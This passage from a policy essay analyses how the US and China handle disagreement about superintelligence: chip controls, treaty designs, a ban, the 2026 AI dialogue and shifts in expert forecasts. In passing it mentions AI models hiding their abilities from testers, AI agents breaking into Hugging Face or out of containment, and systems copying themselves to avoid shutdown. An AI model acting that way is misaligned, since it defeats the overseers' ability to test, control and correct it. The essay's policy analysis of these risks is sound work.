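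Disagreement about superintelligence can't explain all of these tensions. Chipmakers want customers, generals want new tools and presidents want economic growth, whatever they believe about the future of AI. American officials also argued about exporting sensitive technology long before anyone in government took AGI seriously. The documents show that American officials don't share one view of the danger, but not how much more coherent policy would be if they did.

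### One name for every kind of AI

Official vocabulary makes it harder to tell what American officials believe. According to Kitson (2026), in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would rename AI. On the day of the accord, he ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order praises systems that "do much more than imitate" human intelligence, but it defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes programs that suggest films, because the legal definition, as Giella points out, covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set.

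The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Existing legal definitions stand for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". This wording covers a bank with a chatbot as well as a laboratory trying to build a machine more intelligent than humans.

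Politicians outside the administration use the word "superintelligence" differently. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, says Congress will reserve it for large language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Such a ban would outlaw spam filters if it followed the administration's usage, but if it followed Lieu's, it would apply to systems that may not exist yet.

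How often officials mention superintelligence therefore doesn't show how many of them expect it. An official who fears superintelligence in the older sense now has to explain that the memo is not about ordinary software. Vague language can help people who disagree sign the same document, as Amodei's and Sacks's different readings of the accord suggest. But it only postpones the argument until somebody has to decide what the auditors should look for.

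### Five policies under three doctrines

The table below shows what each doctrine seems to recommend if its adherents apply it consistently. Many people hold a mix of these views, so the table describes positions better than it describes individuals.

| | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | For: they widen the lead | Divided: fewer developers can build dangerous systems, but a rival may race harder | Divided: they protect a military edge but lose customers |
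| A crash national project | For: a few months could be decisive | Against: it brings the danger closer | Mostly against: the money would do more good if it helped people use AI |
| Outside audits | For, if they don't slow the work or leak secrets | For, but far from enough | For, if they are cheap and catch faulty products |
| Faster adoption | For, especially in the armed forces | Wary: a society that depends on AI can't easily switch it off | Strongly for: the benefits come from use |
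| A halt | Against, unless rivals verifiably stop too | For | Against: it gives up real benefits to avoid an unlikely danger |

People with opposite goals have supported export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of the controls' intellectual history to AI safety researchers, some of whom, in a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, identified computing power as a key factor. In 2021 and 2022 the concern was misuse of advanced AI in general. It later narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. A hawk can support chip controls to help America reach superintelligence sooner, while a safety researcher can support them to delay it worldwide. They agree until America has a comfortable lead, when the researcher will want to use that lead to work on safety and the hawk will want to extend it.

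A government can combine export controls with export promotion if it sells to its allies and refuses its rivals. The two policies conflict when a rival is also a customer, as China is for Nvidia's H200 chips. According to *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, whether and how far to restrict China's access to cutting-edge chips was still undecided in September 2026, three years after Washington had tightened its controls. Alternating between the two policies could be worse than sticking to either. A ban gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips, and relaxing it later supplies them with American ones while they do so.

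Audits have the widest support, but each camp would want to test for something different. Believers in dominance would check whether a spy could steal the model, people who fear extinction whether it hides its abilities from testers, and believers in replacement whether it works as advertised. Auditors with four weeks and a fixed budget can't do all three checks thoroughly. A crash project would also make independent audits difficult because it would depend on secrecy and speed.

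Adopting AI conflicts with halting its development. Every hospital or army unit that relies on frontier models makes their development harder to stop, and the fees it pays help fund the next model. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists risks governments should prepare for, including national decline from adopting AI too slowly and the gradual displacement of human decision-makers from adopting it too much. A government could try to avoid both by adopting AI quickly for some tasks and keeping it out of others, but its officials would still have to agree on which tasks belong in each group.

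How much adoption matters depends on how AI gives a country power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* sets out ways AGI could strengthen or weaken America's and China's positions in the world, so it does not assume that whoever builds AGI first will automatically dominate. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by leading its development. If so, a country that built AGI second but used it well could overtake the first, and a crash project that neglected adoption would be a poor investment even for a government that cared only about power. This reasoning applies less well to superintelligence, which might bring a military advantage before ordinary businesses had learned to use it.

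### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to persuade people who already accept the case for racing. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability and some way to defeat nuclear deterrence. They then argue that these same assumptions imply three dangers that a state must overcome if it races.

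1. **War.** A rival that understands what superintelligence can do will see the project as a threat to its existence, and may attack before it is finished. The racing state could escape this danger if its rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold its fire because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
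2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the country that made it. A sudden leap in capability would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control.
3. **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own legislature, courts and army as over foreign enemies. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

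Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their term for the RAND model's coordination game. In their illustration, read to match their definition, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor verification might be enough to justify holding back.

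The best reply to the trap argument starts from its proponents' own example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building is then the safer choice, with a 10% risk instead of 20%. The trap argument shows that racing is dangerous, but a government with no treaty available has to compare racing with holding back alone, which may be more dangerous.

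The example leaves out war, however. If a ruinous war counts as equally bad, and w is the chance that building provokes one, the total risk from building is w + 0.1(1 − w). This exceeds the 20% risk from abstaining once w is above about 11%. The comparison also depends on whether Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction. Suppose Chinese engineers would also lose control 10% of the time, and that losing control is L times as bad as Chinese dominance. Ignoring war, the expected harm is 0.1L from building and 0.2 × (0.1L + 0.9) from abstaining, so abstaining is better once L is above 2.25. An official who thinks human extinction would be three times as bad as Chinese rule should hold back, even with no treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *The Free World Must Prevail* says "the free world's very survival" is at stake in the race, might choose a lower value for L.

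Defenders of racing can also deny that both sides share the assumptions. If China's leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, they have little reason to attack, and Rendall and colleagues expect less preventive war where such doubt exists. Katzke and Futerman would say that America then has nobody to race. But American officials might expect China to change its mind in a few years and want to finish before it does. That position is coherent, but it supports starting early more than it supports rushing, because a country whose rival has not started racing has time to be careful. A conspicuous crash project would also probably prompt China to take superintelligence seriously sooner.

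The reply seems to refute the claim that racing is always irrational for a state that believes in decisive advantage. It is a much weaker defense of racing as the best available policy, since a treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make restraint safer than building, even if nobody changed their view of the technology. The trap argument is also weak against officials who only want a general lead in AI, because they don't accept its first assumption.

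### Strategies that do not wait for agreement

Some strategists have stopped trying to settle who is right. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that debates about AI often rest on hidden assumptions and that strategy should allow for several possible futures. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when Washington tightened its chip controls. Sullivan and Feldman add that policy can influence which future arrives, since tighter or looser export controls make it harder or easier for China to catch up. Officials who relax controls because they think China is too far behind to matter may therefore help it close the gap.

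RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, which calls for a tougher AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons, is also meant to work whichever course the technology takes. Frelinger and Mueller want to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, who will presumably know more about what advanced AI can do. They explicitly reject both winning the race and restricting the pace of progress as goals.

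A simple calculation shows why resilience might appeal to a divided government. Suppose a defensive measure costs 1, a disaster would cost 100, and the measure would prevent half the damage. The measure is worth funding if the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. An official who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both vote for it. But if the measure would prevent only 5% of the damage, the threshold rises to 20%, and only the second official should vote for it. Officials who disagree about how likely a disaster is can therefore still agree to fund resilience, provided they agree that the defences would work.

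That condition fails under the more extreme views. If the dominance doctrine is right and a lead of a few months is decisive, a country following AGI Rideout could lose everything because it chose not to race. Its defences might still help against a rival only slightly ahead, and the strategy tries not to disrupt American progress, so it gives up only the extra speed of a crash project. Whether that speed is worth having depends on how serious the dangers described in the Manhattan Trap are.

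If the extinction doctrine is right, the strategy is inadequate for a different reason: it leaves developers free to build a system that nobody can control, and protection against foreign attack won't help once that system escapes. Some of that protection could make matters worse, because the spare power supplies and backup sites that help data centres survive sabotage may also make them harder for their own government to shut down in an emergency. Planners could reduce this problem by building in reliable ways to switch the systems off, but these would give a rival's hackers a new target.

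The strategy costs least if the replacement doctrine is right. The government will have spent money preparing for weapons that never appeared, but better protection for data centres and computer networks would still be useful against ordinary criminals. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is a core part of competing successfully in AI, which is a reason to invest in it even without fear of superintelligence. An official who wants to beat China and one who wants to survive a disaster could both accept that argument.

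Even with a policy of resilience, a president must decide whether to approve a crash project or a halt. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised arguments about AGI into concrete strategies, including a global security architecture that keeps competition reasonably stable. Officials could start on parts of this without agreeing about superintelligence. For example, they might decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down, much as a central bank can announce how it will respond to inflation before knowing what inflation will be. Sceptics who expect the evidence never to appear would give up little by agreeing, and believers would get a commitment that would be much harder to obtain during a crisis.

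## International agreements between governments that disagree

A government will accept an agreement if it believes the agreement would leave it better off and it expects the other side to comply. Two governments can meet both conditions while disagreeing about superintelligence. In the RAND example, the confident country would have welcomed an enforced halt even though its estimate of the danger was only a third of its rival's. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, five years after Kosygin had dismissed McNamara's reasons for doing so.

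Governments can make an agreement without sharing beliefs, but they must be able to look at the same laboratory, test result or accident and agree whether somebody has broken the terms. The less they agree about what makes AI dangerous, the harder it is to write terms they can judge this way. Negotiators can work around this problem in several ways, though each tends to postpone the disagreement or move it somewhere else.

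### Four ways around a disagreement

In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges on the same court often agree about who should win a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the law. They settle the practical question and leave their deeper reasons out of it. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended this approach for AI in "Bridging the Gap" (2021). They thought two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased software and the other about far more capable future systems, could support many of the same policies if they stopped arguing about which worry mattered more.

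In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). People can support that statement whether they think AI might act against its makers or merely think software is unreliable.

Governments that sign an agreement for different reasons can disagree again when they have to apply it to a case it doesn't mention. Suppose an AI system warns a commander of incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the commander has four minutes to decide whether to accept it. An official worried about faulty software may be satisfied because a person made the final decision, but one worried that a very capable system could manipulate people would not be, and the two would again argue about their reasons.

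An if-then commitment deals with disagreement about the future by waiting for evidence. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction", which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. A developer or government promises to have specific protections in place if an AI system shows a specific dangerous ability, and to delay the system if they aren't ready. One of Karnofsky's examples is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Two governments could similarly promise to halt any project whose AI could carry out AI research without people. A sceptic who thinks no system will ever do that would expect never to have to halt a project under this promise.

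An agreement to halt once AI can automate AI research works only if somebody notices the ability in time. A model may hide what it can do, testers may fail to bring it out, and a government that tests its own models has a reason not to look very hard. When the ability appeared, a government that had agreed to halt because it considered automated AI research a fantasy would learn that it had been wrong about what it could gain by continuing. It would also learn something about the danger, so it might keep its word, but its earlier scepticism would no longer be a reason to expect that.

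Contingent contracts go further by using the disagreement. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended them to business negotiators in "Betting on the Future" (1999). If a seller expects a product to do well and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a low price now and an extra payment later if sales pass a target.

Governments can sometimes make a deal because they disagree about how likely an AI risk is. Suppose the United States wants China to promise a halt if AI passes some tripwire by 2032, and the halt would cost China 50 and be worth 40 to the United States (the numbers are invented). If both put the chance of reaching the tripwire at 60%, the promise costs China 30 on average and is worth 24 to the United States, so no payment would satisfy both. The same is true of any other probability they share. But if China puts the chance at 10% and the United States at 60%, China expects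 the promise to cost it only 5, while the United States still values it at 24. Any payment between 5 and 24, perhaps in the form of lower tariffs, would then satisfy both.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract of this kind for AI companies in "The Windfall Clause" (2020). A company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever grew to a noticeable share of the world economy. A company that doubts it will ever earn that much would expect the promise to cost it little.

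It is hard to make the loser pay, because no court could enforce the bet against a state that had just gained a decisive strategic advantage. Quick acceptance might also make the other side suspicious. If China quickly sold its promise for 6, American officials might suspect that Chinese scientists had secretly learned that the tripwire was out of reach, or that Beijing meant to ignore it. The bet is safer when the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions that both sides know about, as much of the disagreement over superintelligence probably does.

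A frightened government can also pay a less worried one to hold back. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, set up a fund to help poorer countries stop using the chemicals that destroy it. They planned to spend $160 million over three years and offered to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did within about two years. A similar deal could work in the RAND example. The confident country refused a treaty because it expected to win, but a payment of more than 0.6 would persuade it to accept. The cautious country would gain 3 by avoiding an evenly matched race, so it could make that payment and still be better off.

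Advanced chips are an obvious inducement for the United States to offer China, but they would help China build what the agreement forbids. They may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. Offering inducements also gives a government a reason to seem unconcerned about the risk, though a government hoping for mutual restraint has a reason to seem afraid.

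### Would banning superintelligence cost a sceptic anything?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two of whose seven authors work at the institute, names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Others included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The preamble lists concerns ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to national security and human extinction, and signatories don't have to share all of them.

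Polls suggest that many Americans also support the measure without accepting the most alarming reason for it. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, only 43% were even somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The polls are two years apart and asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the 64% figure, but that poll found 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Someone could believe that without wanting a ban.

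Supporters of a ban can make a simple argument to sceptics: if superintelligence is impossible, or at least very distant, a government loses nothing by promising not to build it. Let q be the chance that superintelligence would arrive while the ban was in force if nobody had banned it, V its value to the government, and L the ordinary benefits of AI that the ban would sacrifice. The expected cost of the ban is then

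qV + L.

A government that considers superintelligence impossible sets q to zero, so the first term is zero no matter how large V is. If it also believes that L is small, it should sign in exchange for almost any favour, or just to calm a nervous rival. There are precedents for bans that require governments to give up little. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, which neither had much interest in doing.

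The argument persuades only people who doubt that superintelligence is feasible or that it will arrive soon. Someone who expects it soon but thinks it will be easy to control has a high q and an enormous V, and would expect to lose a great deal from the ban. Someone who shares James Fearon's doubt that superintelligence would let one nuclear power conquer another, but has no doubts about feasibility or timing, might expect the same.

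L may not be small even for a government that doubts superintelligence is feasible. Suppose the government puts q at 1% and V at 500, and values the ordinary progress it expects from AI at 200. If the ban sacrifices a tenth of that progress, the government's total loss is 5 + 20 = 25, four-fifths of which is unrelated to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was partly concerned about losses like these. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes its warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

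The warning about China is a good objection to a ban that only the United States observes, but it is much weaker if China observes the ban too. If superintelligence is impossible, as some sceptics believe, Alibaba is wasting whatever it spends on that part of the plan, unless the work also produces other valuable things. Sceptics have reason to worry about China only in that second case, which is probably the real one, since the same chips and models also serve ordinary customers.

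The size of L depends on where negotiators draw the line between permitted and forbidden systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that superintelligence has no agreed definition. Forbidding only finished superintelligent systems would be of little use, because by the time inspectors found one it might be too late. A treaty would have to forbid something earlier and easier to measure, such as training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could reach the forbidden ability with an eighth of the computing after two years. The limit would then have to fall as well, and it would eventually restrict ordinary products. A treaty that placed little burden on a sceptic at signing might therefore place a heavy one on it a few years later.

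A ban can go wrong when its parties place different values on what it prohibits, as happened with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because American officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

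Under a ban on superintelligence, a government that considers it impossible has little to fear from a rival's secret attempt to build it, except that the attempt might produce better ordinary AI. Governments that believe superintelligence is possible have far more to fear, and will insist on inspecting data centres, chip factories and perhaps military laboratories. The sceptic would then have to expose its commercial and military secrets to prevent something it does not expect to happen. Sceptics give up little under a ban only if believers are willing to trust them without inspections, and believers who fear a decisive advantage or extinction probably won't be.

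### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in "Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty" (2012), which examined how people cooperate to avoid a catastrophe when they are unsure how bad it would be or what would trigger it. They had 400 students play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each player €15. The players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

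An equal share was 15 chips, which cost a player €6. If the others gave their shares, a player who gave nothing would save €6 but trigger a loss of €15. Each player therefore had a reason to contribute if they expected the others to, as in a coordination game.

In another version, the players knew only that the catastrophe would cost each of them between €10 and €20. This didn't change their incentives, because even €10 is more than €6. In a third version, they knew the size of the loss but not the threshold, which was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Once the group had contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary return. An expensive chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it. Each player did best by leaving the expense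 to others, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

The players largely followed these incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that people were "virtually assured" to act together to avoid catastrophe when the threshold was known, and that uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, whether or not the players knew how large the loss would be. They still set ambitious targets, but they contributed far less than they had pledged.

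The same researchers tested narrower ranges in "Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points" (2014) and found a sharp dividing line. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrower than this and were almost certain to fail when it was wider. With the payoffs above, contributing an expensive chip is worth the price to the contributor only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, since 0.05 + 15/16 is roughly 1. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a great scientific achievement, but the players would still face the same dilemma.

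AI resembles the version with the unknown threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system can become before its developers lose control of it, or how large a lead would give a state a decisive advantage. Disagreement about whether the result would be human extinction or a terrible disaster that people survive may matter less, since both are worth avoiding.

The comparison is far from exact, though, because the stakes in the laboratory were small. If each player had stood to lose more than €95, an expensive chip would have been worth buying even though the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the game would again have been a coordination game. A government that fears extinction might see AI the same way. But then the size of the catastrophe matters after all, and a rival that expects a milder one may not do its share.

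Coordinating on AI is harder in other respects. The students' chips added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. But if a single laboratory can cross the threshold, one country's restraint may do nothing to offset another's recklessness. The students also had nothing to gain from causing a catastrophe, whereas a state that presses ahead with AI may hope to win the race. And the students all had the same information about where the threshold might be, so they were uncertain but didn't disagree. A government that is sure the threshold is decades away has even less reason to hold back than a student who knew it might be close.

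Unlike the students, negotiators can agree on a legal limit well short of any plausible danger and punish whoever crosses it, so that the parties face a known threshold even if they don't know where the real one is. If-then commitments try to do this. But the further the limit is from the danger, the more ordinary progress it prevents, and the less a sceptic will like it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

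The United States and China have not tried to negotiate such a limit. When Trump visited China in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

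Days later Xi paid a state visit to Washington, after which the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and China's State Council of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the State Council's announcement didn't use it.

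The difference in vocabulary may be harmless, since the American term legally covers all AI. The governments also emphasised different things. According to Lonergan, the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to prevent misuse. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

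Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. An American official who saw the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an early sign of losing control might think it should be reported to Beijing, but one who saw it as a private company's testing mistake would see no reason to report it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent said in November that each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models, and that they would exchange advice on testing models before release. He didn't say when the channel would open or how the alerts would work.

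Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (2026). He also said they had discussed superintelligence, without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

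The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day, in an interview reported by AsiaOne. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI-controlled drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might well comply with the other two. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding.

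The September deal mainly uses one of the four devices, agreement on a measure without agreement on reasons. Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Beijing could value the same channel as a step towards keeping AI under human control, which Lonergan notes it considers a matter of the Party's security as well as international security. The channel also resembles an if-then commitment, because each side is to notify the other if something serious happens. But "serious" is not defined, so neither side could show that the other had broken its word.

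Agreements on "joint guardrails" and "human control" resemble a kind Sunstein described, in which people endorse a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases, as when the drafters of a constitution all endorse equality. They are closer to the reverse of what he recommended for judges. Such agreements are easy to announce, and they leave each party free to carry on as before.

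The record contains no sign of a contingent contract or a payment for restraint. In September, the two countries extended a tariff truce by two months, and China agreed to import more American coal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The reports don't link these trade concessions to AI. Washington could have offered to loosen its chip restrictions in exchange for restraint, but it tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

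Lonergan classes the September measures with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals took to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which is also meant to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Such measures are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives, which may be why governments that disagree about it could accept them.

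The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is still the clearest of these commitments, and it concerns a danger that both governments already recognised. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and escalation. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly attributes Cold War cooperation to the superpowers' agreement that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. These examples partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but the parties shared a belief about one kind of accident, which they could hold while disagreeing about almost everything else.

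Diplomacy in 2026 has shown that governments can agree to talk without a common view of superintelligence. It hasn't shown whether they could also agree to limit their most advanced AI, because neither the United States nor China has yet given up anything it wanted. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If their officials define an "incident" by then, each side will have had to tell the other, at least roughly, what it fears.

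## Whether beliefs will converge in time

Amadori and colleagues fear that doubts about superintelligence will end only when it is "possibly too late" to act. The deadline depends on how long governments need to act once they are convinced. If they need three years to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections, and dangerous systems are five years away, sceptics have two years to change their minds. If dangerous systems are only two years away, the agreement would come a year too late even if sceptics changed their minds today.

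Sceptics don't have to end up agreeing with believers, though. In the RAND model, two governments with very different estimates of the danger can both hold back, provided both estimates are high enough. So agreement matters less than whether enough doubtful officials raise their estimates to that level, and what would lead them to do so.

### Eight weeks of argument

Argument alone seems to change beliefs about AI risk very little. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were specialists. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration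 on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their views converged so little. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that an earlier, larger tournament also produced little convergence. Opponents in other fields do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of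 the rest said it was complicated.

Arithmetic helps explain why sceptics can seem immovable. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% sees an event that was ten times as likely to happen if the worried group is right. The estimate rises to about 1.2%, which still looks dismissive. A second, independent event of the same strength raises it to 11%, and a third to 55%. Someone who follows the rules of probability may therefore appear unmoved by most of the evidence and then change sides suddenly. This supports Amadori and colleagues' fear, because a government led by such people would show little alarm until the evidence was nearly complete.

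The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the researchers expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, though a surprising answer could close more.

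### What the mathematics results changed

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Few forecasters had expected these results so soon. A year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040.

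Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind that autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI by 2030 that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than far exceeding them. He reasons that today's systems excel at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research consists largely of such problems. AI researchers mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, whereas mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability.

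In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics twenty years ago promised to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. He complains that many now dismiss both feats and name a further one instead. The complaint is fair against anyone who made that promise, but less so against sceptics whose doubts were never about mathematics.

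Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of these. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives a chance of about 10–20% that AI will set off a rapid, software-only feedback loop within three years. He doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed amount of computing power. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives him little reason to change his forecasts, because AI could have produced it whether or not that loop would stall. The journalist Derek Thompson similarly separates AI's abilities from their effects. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, quotes a Fields medallist saying that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research", but does not expect hundreds of millions of jobs to disappear within five years.

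Still, the remaining disagreement is narrower than it was. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who counts himself a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, says that the strongest sceptical arguments are now about the speed and scale of change rather than its direction. He also grants that none of them is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the believers might be right. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not. Both agreed that the world needs a plan and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. However, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, so they would still give a president different advice on the most important decision.

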